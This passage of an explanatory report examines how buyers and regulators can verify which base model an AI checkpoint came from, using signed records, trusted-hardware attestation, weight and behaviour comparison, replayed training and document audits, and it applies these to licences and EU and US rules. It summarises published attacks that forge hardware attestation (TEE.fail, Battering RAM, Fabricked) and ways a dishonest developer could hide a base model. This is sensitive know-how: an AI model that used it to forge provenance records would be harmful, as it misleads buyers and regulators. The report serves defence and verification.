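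made from Y: 0.9⁴ = 66%

not made from X: 0.9¹⁵ = 21%

The fifteen documents may still not be enough. If Cursor had signed Composer 2, a chain that ended there would have satisfied the rule without mentioning Kimi. A buyer who must avoid X therefore needs either a statement from each of the eight publishers that its model has no link to X, or attestations that all eight models started from random weights.

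The attested random start is the only one of these that doesn't require trusting the publisher, and nobody has demonstrated it for a language model much larger than GPT-2. For larger models, buyers can currently expect at most a signed denial from the original publisher and attested records of every later step. These are still useful, because the buyer then has to trust only the original publisher and not everyone who has modified the model.

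### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also copy much of what X does without using its weights, for example by asking X a million questions and training a new model on the answers. Whether they fine-tune Y or start from random weights, the record will correctly show the starting weights. It won't mention X, although most of the new model's abilities may come from X.

The record contains a digest of the data, which identifies the text but doesn't show who wrote it. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL\*M to certify dataset processing and chat sessions as well as training, so a developer could use it to prove that a particular model wrote the answers. But a dishonest developer would generate them on another computer and supply them as an ordinary file.

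This is the same gap as with the altered copy of X, but harder to close, because text has no equivalent of a random start. A developer who collects text from the web will also pick up answers that other people got from X and posted there, so even an honest developer could rarely certify that a large dataset contains none. Enforcing a contract that forbids training on X's outputs therefore depends on the developer's account and on audits of how they gathered the data.

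### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Everything so far assumes that a valid quote is genuine. In 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a machine can cheaply forge one.

The WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue University) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham) attacks both worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap exposed secrets in memory that SGX was supposed to protect, while Battering RAM let an attacker read and change that memory. Intel (2025) accepts that attackers could use either one to obtain attestation keys. The equipment cost about $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

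TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and is worse for anyone who relies on attested training. It works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, including those that run TDX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while running their own GPU work without protection. They spent less than $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same.

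An uploader with such a key could write a record containing the approved measurement 4ab9d0, the base c41e70 and any output digest without running the job. Of the checks on the hospital's list, only the one on the processor's unique identifier could still expose the forgery.

The results for AMD were less damaging to lineage. Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's signing key from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newer processors, but did not report extracting the chip's attestation key, which stays in a separate security processor. However, an attacker who can change protected memory may not need the attestation key. They could swap the model's weights during the run, and the chip would sign a genuine quote for the result.

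Intel considers such attacks outside the protection it offers, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness by updating existing chips. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, also sees no realistic prospect of a hardware fix soon. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

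### Attacks that need no physical access

In 2026, two groups forged AMD attestation reports using only software, which attestation is supposed to prevent.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, an attack on AMD's Infinity Fabric. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host could use it to read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation, with a 100% success rate (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, and AMD has issued firmware patches for three generations of its server processors.

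The other attack, by Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, affects the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, the EPYC 7003 series. AMD derives each signing key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so that a machine with old firmware can't be passed off as an updated one. Shen and Qin extracted the secret, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. Asad and colleagues say that AMD patched the weakness the attack began with, but neither a patch nor a minimum firmware version helps with a chip whose secret somebody already has. The quote identifies the processor model, so a cautious verifier could refuse records from that generation.

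| Attack | What failed | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of SGX memory, including attestation keys | Physical access, about $1,000 | Outside Intel's protection |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Physical access, under $50 | Outside Intel's protection; optional mode on newer chips helps |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel attestation, and NVIDIA attestation that depends on it; secrets in AMD machines | Physical access, under $1,000 | No fix planned |
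| Fabricked (2026) | AMD memory protection and attestation | Control of the host's firmware | Firmware patches |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD attestation for any firmware version, first generation only | Control of the host's software and firmware | Patch for the first step |

A fix is most useful to a verifier if the quote shows whether a machine has it. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed two more SEV-SNP flaws that a host administrator could exploit. It had already sent corrected firmware to server makers, but its table of fixes no longer gives the values that a verifier could look for in the quote, because AMD removed them in September. The hospital might have to ask the cloud host whether it had installed the update.

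AMD handled another case better. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that needs physical access, which AMD considers outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD still released mitigations and listed a bit that verifiers can check.

### Who owns the machine

Chip makers designed this technology for a customer who rents a computer and doesn't trust the company that operates it. Asad and colleagues point out that this customer still trusts the operator not to tamper physically with the running hardware. In a lineage check, the uploader is the person under suspicion and has a reason to cheat. If the uploader also owns the machine, the design relies on them not to tamper with it.

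An owner also has plenty of time and can work in private. On an Intel machine, they need to extract a key only once to forge as many records as they like, for about the price of a laptop. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft, and a forged record looks just like a real one. A hardware record from an uploader's own machine is therefore only a little better than a signed statement from the same person. It would stop casual cheating but not someone with a serious financial motive.

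An uploader who rents a protected virtual machine from a large cloud company can't open the server or replace its firmware. The host can, but it has little interest in the ancestry of one customer's model. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a host that physically attacked its own customers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That seems reasonable for a host with thousands of customers, but it doesn't apply if the host made the model.

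### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary quote shows which software ran but not where. An uploader could claim to have used a well-known cloud and produce the record at home. The hospital needs a second signed statement, this time from the host, and there are several ways to provide one:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for cloud companies that register with it | AMD machines only |
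| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner or cloud host | Intel machines only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own certificate authority | A prototype |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud host, through a TPM | Tested on Intel TDX in one cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a shared register | Slow and costly registration |

In Sakurai's scheme, for example, the cloud host signs a certificate that contains the processor's unique identifier. The hospital checks that this identifier matches the one in the quote or in the chip maker's certificates. An uploader at home can't use the host's certificate, because the identifiers won't match. Extracting the attestation key from their own chip doesn't help, since Intel's certificate ties that key to that chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

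A certificate of this kind is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it. Anyone can set up a certificate authority and certify their own server, so the hospital again needs a list of hosts it trusts.

The host also has to withdraw its endorsement when it sells a machine. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a format for Intel's version, in which the endorsement expires after a fixed period. The default in Intel's software is five years. If a host sold a server after three years, the machine could still appear to belong to the host for another two. A careful host would issue shorter-lived endorsements and renew them.

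With a good host, a forger would need the host's help or an unpatched flaw they could exploit from inside a rented machine. That is a large improvement, but it makes the host a root of trust alongside the chip makers.

### Weight Custody Manifests

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in protected hardware, released an open standard that uses attestation to control access to a model's weights. A Weight Custody Manifest lets the model's developer keep the weights encrypted until a customer's machine proves that it is running approved software. A key server then releases the decryption key to that machine.

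This controls where weights run, but the attestation doesn't show where they came from, because it describes the software about to receive the key, not the training run that produced the model. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* says that the manifest can link to an OMS signature for evidence of origin, and the standard's test suite includes cases on derived models. Those links would have to meet the same chain-ending rule as any others.

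*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence, although OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real chips. The scheme can't distinguish a legitimate attestation key from a stolen one, so physical attacks threaten it too. It does little for open-weight models, which anyone can download unencrypted.

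### What attestation would cost open communities

Many people who fine-tune and quantize models do it at home, on hardware that can't produce these records. Intel has dropped SGX from its consumer chips, and Chuang and colleagues note that TDX and the server version of SGX need at least eight memory modules. PAL\*M's tests used an H100, a data-centre GPU. A volunteer would have to rent a machine, which is probably better anyway because a record from a home computer proves little.

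Renting the hardware need not be expensive. If a protected H100 costs $4 an hour, the 4.4-hour fine-tune in PAL\*M's tests would cost about $18, and the 13-minute quantization less than a dollar. But volunteers can already do this work on their own computers for the price of electricity, and they would also have to learn unfamiliar, fragile tools. A hub that required attestation for every derived model would lose many of these volunteers.

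The records also depend on very few companies. Intel and AMD make the processors in all the systems described here, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. Arm has a similar design, but Sakurai could not find production hardware to test in 2026. If one of these companies revokes the certificates for a range of chips after an attack, honest users' old records become suspect along with forged ones. Users can protect themselves by logging each record when they make it.

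The bigger obstacle for companies may be their training code. PAL\*M keeps the data and the weights private, but the verifier still has to know what the measured program does. A secret program could record Y's digest and then train from a copy of X hidden among its own files.

A company can reduce the problem by using public training software and keeping only its data and settings secret, as long as the settings can't make the program load another model. If the code itself contains valuable methods, the company could show it to an auditor, who would sign the measurement of the approved version. Any change to the code produces a new measurement, so the auditor would have to approve every release. AMD's chips make this slightly easier because a verifier can accept any image that a particular key holder has authorised. If the auditor holds that key, customers don't need a new list of measurements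 for each release.

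## Check lineage when the record is missing

Most checkpoints that a hospital finds on a model hub will have no signed statement of lineage and no hardware record, and many won't declare a base model. If the hospital can download the weights, it can still compare them with those of a suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights remain close to its parent's. Models trained separately from scratch start with different random weights, so there is no reason to expect their corresponding weights to be similar, even if the models have the same design and learned from similar text.

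Comparing weights also detects a slightly altered copy of model X that a digest check misses, because nearly all of the copy's weights are unchanged.

### Comparing two sets of weights

In April 2026 the network-equipment company Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* describes how the tool compares two models:

1. **Architecture.** The tool reads the configuration files and compares the number of layers, their width and other design choices.
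2. **Tokenizer.** It measures how far the two vocabularies overlap. This result appears in the report but does not affect the score, because many unrelated models share a tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia, for example, both use the one from GPT-NeoX.
3. **Embeddings.** An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text such as a word. The tool picks a set of words, calculates how similar each is to every other within the first model, and does the same within the second. It then checks whether the two tables of similarities agree. It also compares how long the embeddings are.
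4. **Normalization layers.** These small layers rescale the numbers that pass between the large ones, and fine-tuning changes them very little. The tool joins their weights into one long list per model and compares the lists.
5. **Weight matrices.** These hold most of the model. The tool compares corresponding layers directly, and also compares how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last.
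6. **Score.** A weighted average of the results from steps 3 to 5 gives a number up to 1, called the identity score. If the tool can't compute one of the results, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that result out.

Even unrelated models score above zero on some of these measures. Any two competent models will place "doctor" closer to "nurse" than to "river", so their tables of word similarities will agree to some extent. The threshold for declaring a match therefore has to come from testing pairs of models known to be unrelated.

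Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones, with a threshold of 0.70. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which correspond to these counts:

| | Tool reports a match | Tool reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantized model in the test, including those another organisation had released under a new name. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic architectural changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers half as wide. That explains the three missed pairs better than the one false match, which was between two unrelated models.

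The real error rates may be higher. Cisco also used a benchmark of 111 pairs, apparently the same one, to set each result's weight in the score, and a tool tends to do well on the examples used to adjust it. One false match in 56 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%.

Users should also judge lineage by the tool's identity score rather than its headline verdict. Version 1.0.0 gives "Confirmed Match" to any two models with sufficiently similar architectures, regardless of their weights. But as Cisco notes in its announcement, a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently.

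Even a correct match doesn't show which model was derived from which. If models A and B match, A may come from B, B may come from A, or both may come from a third model. Release dates often settle this, but not if one maker kept its model private for a year before releasing it.

### Many candidates, many false matches

The kit can also scan one model against a database of about 150 base models. Suppose the hospital scans a model that has exactly one true parent in the database, and take the false-match rate to be 1 in 56:

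149 unrelated models × 1/56 = 2.7 wrong matches

The true parent will probably appear as well, so the hospital gets three or four matches, one of them correct. If it could compare the model with all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, it would get more than 50,000 wrong matches.

The actual results may be much better. Cisco chose some of its unrelated pairs because they were hard to tell apart, and the scan skips models of very different size. But to keep false matches to at most one in every hundred scans in this example, the tool could make no more than one in 14,900 comparisons. Showing that it was this accurate would take testing about 45,000 unrelated pairs without a false match.

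Such a test would be manageable because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. The 150 models in Cisco's database form 11,175 pairs. Somebody would have to remove the related pairs, but the rest would give a far better estimate than 56 pairs can.

The problem mostly disappears if the hospital asks only whether the model comes from one named parent, X, because a single comparison has only one chance of a false match. A high score is also more convincing if the hospital already had some reason to suspect X, such as a line of code that mentions it.

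### Following the path of a fine-tune

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether the difference between two models looks like the result of fine-tuning, which goes further than checking whether the models look alike.

They first build a third model, the evolution model, from the weights that the parent had before its own training, the parent's finished weights and the suspected child's weights:

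evolution model = initial weights + parent − child

If a weight started at 0.10, reached 0.50 in the parent and is 0.47 in the child, its value in the evolution model is 0.13. The evolution model is supposed to represent the knowledge lost in going from the parent to the child.

Next, the method puts the same 300 questions to all three language models, collects five answers to each, and turns each model's answers into a list of numbers. A small neural network, trained on known pairs of parents and children, combines the child's list with the evolution model's. If the result closely matches the parent's list, the method reports a direct link.

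| Model family | True links detected | False matches | Earlier method: true links detected | Earlier method: false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 2% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99% | 1% | 79% | 21% |

These are good results, but they come from only 27 Llama models and 51 Qwen models. Because developers rarely publish the random weights they began with, Shang and colleagues used Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B as the initial weights, a fine-tune of it as the parent, and fine-tunes of that parent as the children. So the test mostly measures whether the method can tell which Llama fine-tune a model came from, and less whether it can tell that a model came from Llama at all. The paper also gives a proof that only true descendants can pass, but the proof more or less assumes that unrelated models will fail, so the measured error rates are better evidence.

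The score falls with each generation. In families of small image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. A verifier can therefore set one threshold for any relationship and a higher one for direct parents. A grandparent presented as the parent will probably score below the higher threshold.

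Small random changes to the weights had no noticeable effect on the method, but removing a large share of the weights weakened it, especially for language models, though by then the models also performed much worse. Distillation into a different architecture weakened it most. For an image classifier, the detection rate fell from 99% to 76% when the distilled model was fairly accurate, and to 36% when it was poor. Cisco's kit had similar trouble with distillation and with models whose makers had rebuilt the vocabulary. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated, particularly if the newer one has been heavily modified.

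### Nemotron and Qwen: weights and behaviour side by side

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a convenient test of these methods because NVIDIA has documented where they came from. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from weights that NVIDIA trained itself. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether two independent methods could recover those groups.

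The first method was the identity score from Cisco's kit. The second, from the company VAIL, compares behaviour. VAIL gives every model the same input and records each model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next piece of text. It uses a simpler linear calculation to approximate how the model turns input into logits, then summarises that calculation as a list of numbers (the sizes of its eigenvalues). Models with similar lists behave similarly.

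For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its nearest neighbours were Qwen models. They checked the 15 nearest of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 nearest of the 1,159 in VAIL's.

| Documented origin of the weights | Cisco: Nemotron models | Cisco: Qwen share of neighbours | VAIL: Nemotron models | VAIL: Qwen share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
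| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | – | 12.0% | – | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, almost none of the shuffles produced an ordering as clear. So the trace of Qwen remained after NVIDIA's further training and release under a new name.

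The middle row shows that NVIDIA's own models are no closer to Qwen by weights than chance would predict, but are somewhat closer by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, and learning from that data could make a model behave like Qwen without sharing any of its weights. Chang and colleagues mention this explanation but can't rule out others, such as the different contents of the two catalogues.

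The two groups overlap a lot despite their different averages. In VAIL's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for models built on NVIDIA's weights. In Cisco's, both groups ranged from 7% to 33%. A buyer therefore couldn't tell where a model came from by counting its neighbours. The study shows that the signals exist across groups of models, but it gives no error rate for judging a single model.

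Behaviour is still worth checking when the weights are unavailable or the architectures differ too much to compare. But VAIL's method needs logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### The dispute over Solar Open

In January 2026, a single similarity score nearly discredited Upstage, a South Korean startup. The company had just released Solar Open, a model with 100 billion weights, as its entry in a government competition that required contestants to train their models from scratch.

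On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' normalization layers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

He had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It can mislead if all the numbers are positive and close together, as they often are in these layers. Take two short lists:

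A = 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1

B = 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1

To get the cosine similarity, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products (4.00) and divide by the product of the lists' lengths (4.04). The answer is 0.99, although knowing whether an entry in A is high or low tells you nothing about the same entry in B. The Pearson correlation removes this effect by first subtracting each list's average, which is 1.0 for both. What remains is:

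A = −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1

B = −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1

Now the products cancel out and the correlation is exactly 0.

Upstage made this argument at a live-streamed public session on 2 January. It also pointed out that the layers in question made up only about 0.0004% of the model, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Ko apologised the next day for publishing the claim before cross-checking it.

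Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later withdrew the original inference. It added the comparisons that the first analysis had lacked, with a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air called INTELLECT-3 and with Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
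| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, GLM-4.5-Air was closer to Microsoft's model than to Solar Open. One comparison with an unrelated model would have been enough to show that the score meant very little. (Cisco's kit also uses cosine similarity for normalization layers, but only as one of five results.)

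The new analysis removed the evidence for copying but did not prove that Upstage had trained the model from scratch. Sionic AI itself says that normalization layers alone are not enough to tell. The evidence for training from scratch came from Upstage's records. According to KoreaTechDesk, the company used the session to show training logs, saved checkpoints and a curve of the model's errors, which started high and fell gradually. A model that began with copied weights would normally have predicted text well from the first step.

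A panel of ten outside specialists then reviewed the contestants' technical reports and training logs for the government. Upstage advanced to the second round on 15 January (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026), but some evaluators criticised it for not crediting open-source models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026).

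Naver Cloud, which had reused the weights of a Qwen encoder (the part of a model that processes images or sound), was disqualified in the same round. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% for the image encoder. This is close to the misleading scores in the Solar Open dispute, but here the suspicion was right, and Naver admitted the reuse.

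### Repeating part of the training

The panel read Upstage's logs, but a company could in principle invent a log. Checkpoints that really lead from one to the next are harder to invent, and an auditor can test them by repeating some of the training.

Suppose the medical company fine-tuned `example-8b` for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. It gives an auditor the checkpoints, the data in the order the program used it, the settings and the code. The auditor loads the checkpoint from step 340, trains for 10 steps and compares the result with the company's checkpoint from step 350. Checking five of the 100 segments this way takes about 5% of the original computing time.

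This check doesn't need a special chip, but the company has to plan ahead. The weights in 100 checkpoints take up 1.6 TB, and the company usually has to save additional numbers for the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. The auditor also sees the clinical notes, and the hospital that supplied them may not allow that.

As with AFTUNE, random checks are poor at catching a swapped base model. If the company switched from `example-8b` to X between two checkpoints, an auditor who repeated five of the 100 segments would miss the switch 95% of the time. It is better to compare every checkpoint with the next one, which requires no training, and then repeat the segments with the largest changes. Swapping in an unrelated model would cause an enormous change. The auditor should also confirm that the first checkpoint matches the laboratory's signed digest,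 because if the company had started from X, there would be no swap to detect.

The auditor usually has to allow for rounding differences, and a careful cheat can exploit that allowance. The auditor can reduce it, sometimes to zero, by using the same type of GPU and running software that fixes the order of calculations.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The company could keep the clinical notes private by using a zero-knowledge proof. It first publishes commitments to the base model, the data and the result. A commitment, much like a digest, fixes the contents without revealing them. The company's software then translates each training step into a long list of equations and produces a proof that all of them hold. The auditor can check the proof far more quickly than they could repeat the training, and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. They also don't have to allow for rounding differences,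 because the equations specify every rounding.

The obstacle is the cost. At the 15 minutes per training step that Chantasantitam and colleagues cite for a small image classifier, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take

1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours

or more than ten days. A model with 8 billion weights needs vastly more arithmetic at each step. The method could become practical sooner for an adapter, which has far fewer weights to update, but the proof must still cover the calculations that run through the base model.

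Even a proof that took less compute would, like a chain of hardware records, have to end with either a known publisher's signature on the committed weights or proof that training started from random weights.

### Auditing the documents

These comparisons reveal little about models that shaped the training data. Such models may leave no visible trace in the weights, but developers often mention them in a technical report, a dataset's description or a training script. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system built to find them.

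ModSleuth uses an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to read a model's official documents and code. It lists every model and dataset that contributed, identifies the exact version each name refers to, and records the passage that supports each link. Then it repeats the process for each of those models and datasets. Some chains it found were eight links long.

The researchers applied it to four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. It found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI model confirmed against the cited sources. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best general-purpose system they tried, found 314. A broader count, which includes links found while investigating other models, was 1,654. Only 28 of those were cases where one model's weights came from another's, while 350 involved operations on training data, such as a model generating or filtering it.

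The model card for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 lists the dataset FineMath. A classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3 70B chose the pages for FineMath. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's output to improve other language models. Someone who read only SmolLM3's card wouldn't know to ask whether ratings used in this way count as such output, which is an open legal question.

"Verified" here means only that the second AI model checked that a document supports the claim. Nobody checked whether the document is true. ModSleuth also finds only what developers have disclosed, so a company that publishes nothing will appear to have no dependencies. For this reason, Adhikesaven and colleagues warn against comparing models by the number of dependencies found.

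Standard records would make such audits easier. Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, has designed a record in which a developer lists the datasets behind a model and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. This puts the developer's claims in a form that others can find and compare. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) stress in *Tiny model, full provenance* that the project does not decide whether the claims are true.

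### How the evidence compares with a signature

Unlike checking a signature, comparing weights tests directly whether two models are related, so it doesn't rely on anyone's word. However, the comparison has an error rate and can't identify the person responsible, as a signature can.

| Evidence | What the verifier needs | What it can show about the base model | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
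| Signed statement | The signer's public key | Which base the signer named | The signer lied or made a mistake |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | That the models probably share weights | A poor threshold, or drastic changes since copying |
| Behaviour comparison | Outputs from both models | That the models behave alike | Shared training data |
| Repeated training | Checkpoints, data, settings and code | That the repeated steps lead from one checkpoint to the next | Unchecked steps, or changes small enough to pass as rounding |
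| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A proof from the developer | That the whole run started from the committed weights | A committed base that nobody has identified |
| Document audit | Public documents | Which models the developer disclosed | Omissions and false statements |

Cisco's rules reflect these limits. Labeling two models as related requires official documentation that names the parent, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis. Statistical similarity is not enough, though it can justify an investigation.

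A signed statement and a weight comparison work well together. If the company has signed a claim that `example-8b-clinic` came from c41e70, the hospital only has to compare that pair, which avoids the many false matches a scan can produce. An ordinary fine-tune should score high, so a high score supports the claim, and a low one gives the hospital good grounds to ask for the saved checkpoints.

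## Choose what hubs, buyers and regulators should require

Several laws, licences and purchasing rules now depend on which model another was derived from. Few specify what counts as evidence, so the people applying them often have only the uploader's declaration.

### European duties for people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission, providers must comply with copyright law, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone who modifies another organisation's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission (2025) explained when this happens in guidelines published that July.

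The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission assumes a significant change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this figure a rule of thumb.

Suppose the laboratory trained `example-8b` on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

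6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, the threshold for becoming a provider. If the medical software company fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens, it used about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

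For a much larger modification, the answer can depend on what the modifier knows about the base model. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model's training took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Someone who used 10²³ operations to alter `example-8b` would therefore fall below the threshold if they knew how much computation its training took, and above it if they couldn't even estimate the amount.

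This rewards people who keep records, but it also gives modifiers a reason to lie. They could raise the threshold by naming a similar model that took more computing power to train, or they could understate how much they used themselves. Without other evidence, a regulator would have to take both figures on trust. A signed statement would put the claim on record, and a hardware record could support it.

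Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law, as the European Commission (2025) noted when it consulted on the guidelines.

### Licences that require the base model's name

Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a model built from it must begin the new model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has a narrower rule. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. (Cursor says it had a separate commercial arrangement.)

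To enforce these terms, a licensor has to establish which model the maker started from. Uploader declarations help it find people who comply, but someone who breaks the licence will usually also leave out the base model's name. The licensor then needs some other reason for suspicion, and has to compare the models' weights, or their behaviour if the weights are private.

Both licences require a name but not a digest. The name "Llama-3.1-clinic" satisfies Meta's naming rule but doesn't identify the checkpoint the maker used, so it is little help to someone tracing a flaw in a particular release.

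### American rules that exclude developers

In the United States, the rules mostly concern Chinese models. They differ in legal force and in how far they cover derived models:

| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1532 | In force | AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or related companies, in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it |
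| The same act, section 6604 | In force | DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems |
| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | In force; dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October | DeepSeek products in civilian agencies, and other companies' products developed with them |
| Contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) | Revised draft of June 2026 | Language models that process government data |
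| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill, still before Congress on 19 October 2026 | AI from companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in federal agencies |
| Public disclosure rule | Under discussion in November 2026 | US companies' use of Chinese models |

Section 1532, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. It doesn't mention fine-tunes, so if an American startup fine-tunes a DeepSeek model, a lawyer could argue that the startup developed the result. The section also covers companies in which High Flyer holds at least a 20% stake, and a signature doesn't identify the signer's owners. Freshfields concludes that contractors have to investigate the origins of an AI system and the ownership behind it.

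The Homeland Security order is broader. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it as covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That probably includes the startup's fine-tune, but it is less clear whether it includes a model merely trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Agencies can request exceptions, and private businesses can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

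To comply with either rule, a supplier has to show that a checkpoint has no link to DeepSeek, which is the hardest thing to prove about one. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which it made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on text written by its own R1 model. A weight comparison should match it with Llama. If someone else fine-tunes DeepSeek's version and declares only Llama as the base, a buyer who checks the weights against that declaration will find a match, even though the declaration omits DeepSeek's training. To catch the omission, the buyer would have to compare the weights with DeepSeek's release too, or require a record of every stage of the model's development.

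### When the seller's word is enough

Officials might handle a seller's claim about a checkpoint's origin the way an existing rule handles claims about telecommunications equipment. Under the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a seller states whether it will supply equipment from companies such as Huawei. If it says no, the contracting officer may rely on that answer unless they have an independent reason to doubt it.

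That works well enough for a radio, since the seller knows who made it and an inspector can open the case. A seller of AI software may know only what it read about a model's origin in a model card. A contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, but one that innocently repeats an uploader's false declaration has not knowingly lied, and the uploader, who may be anonymous and abroad, never signed the contract.

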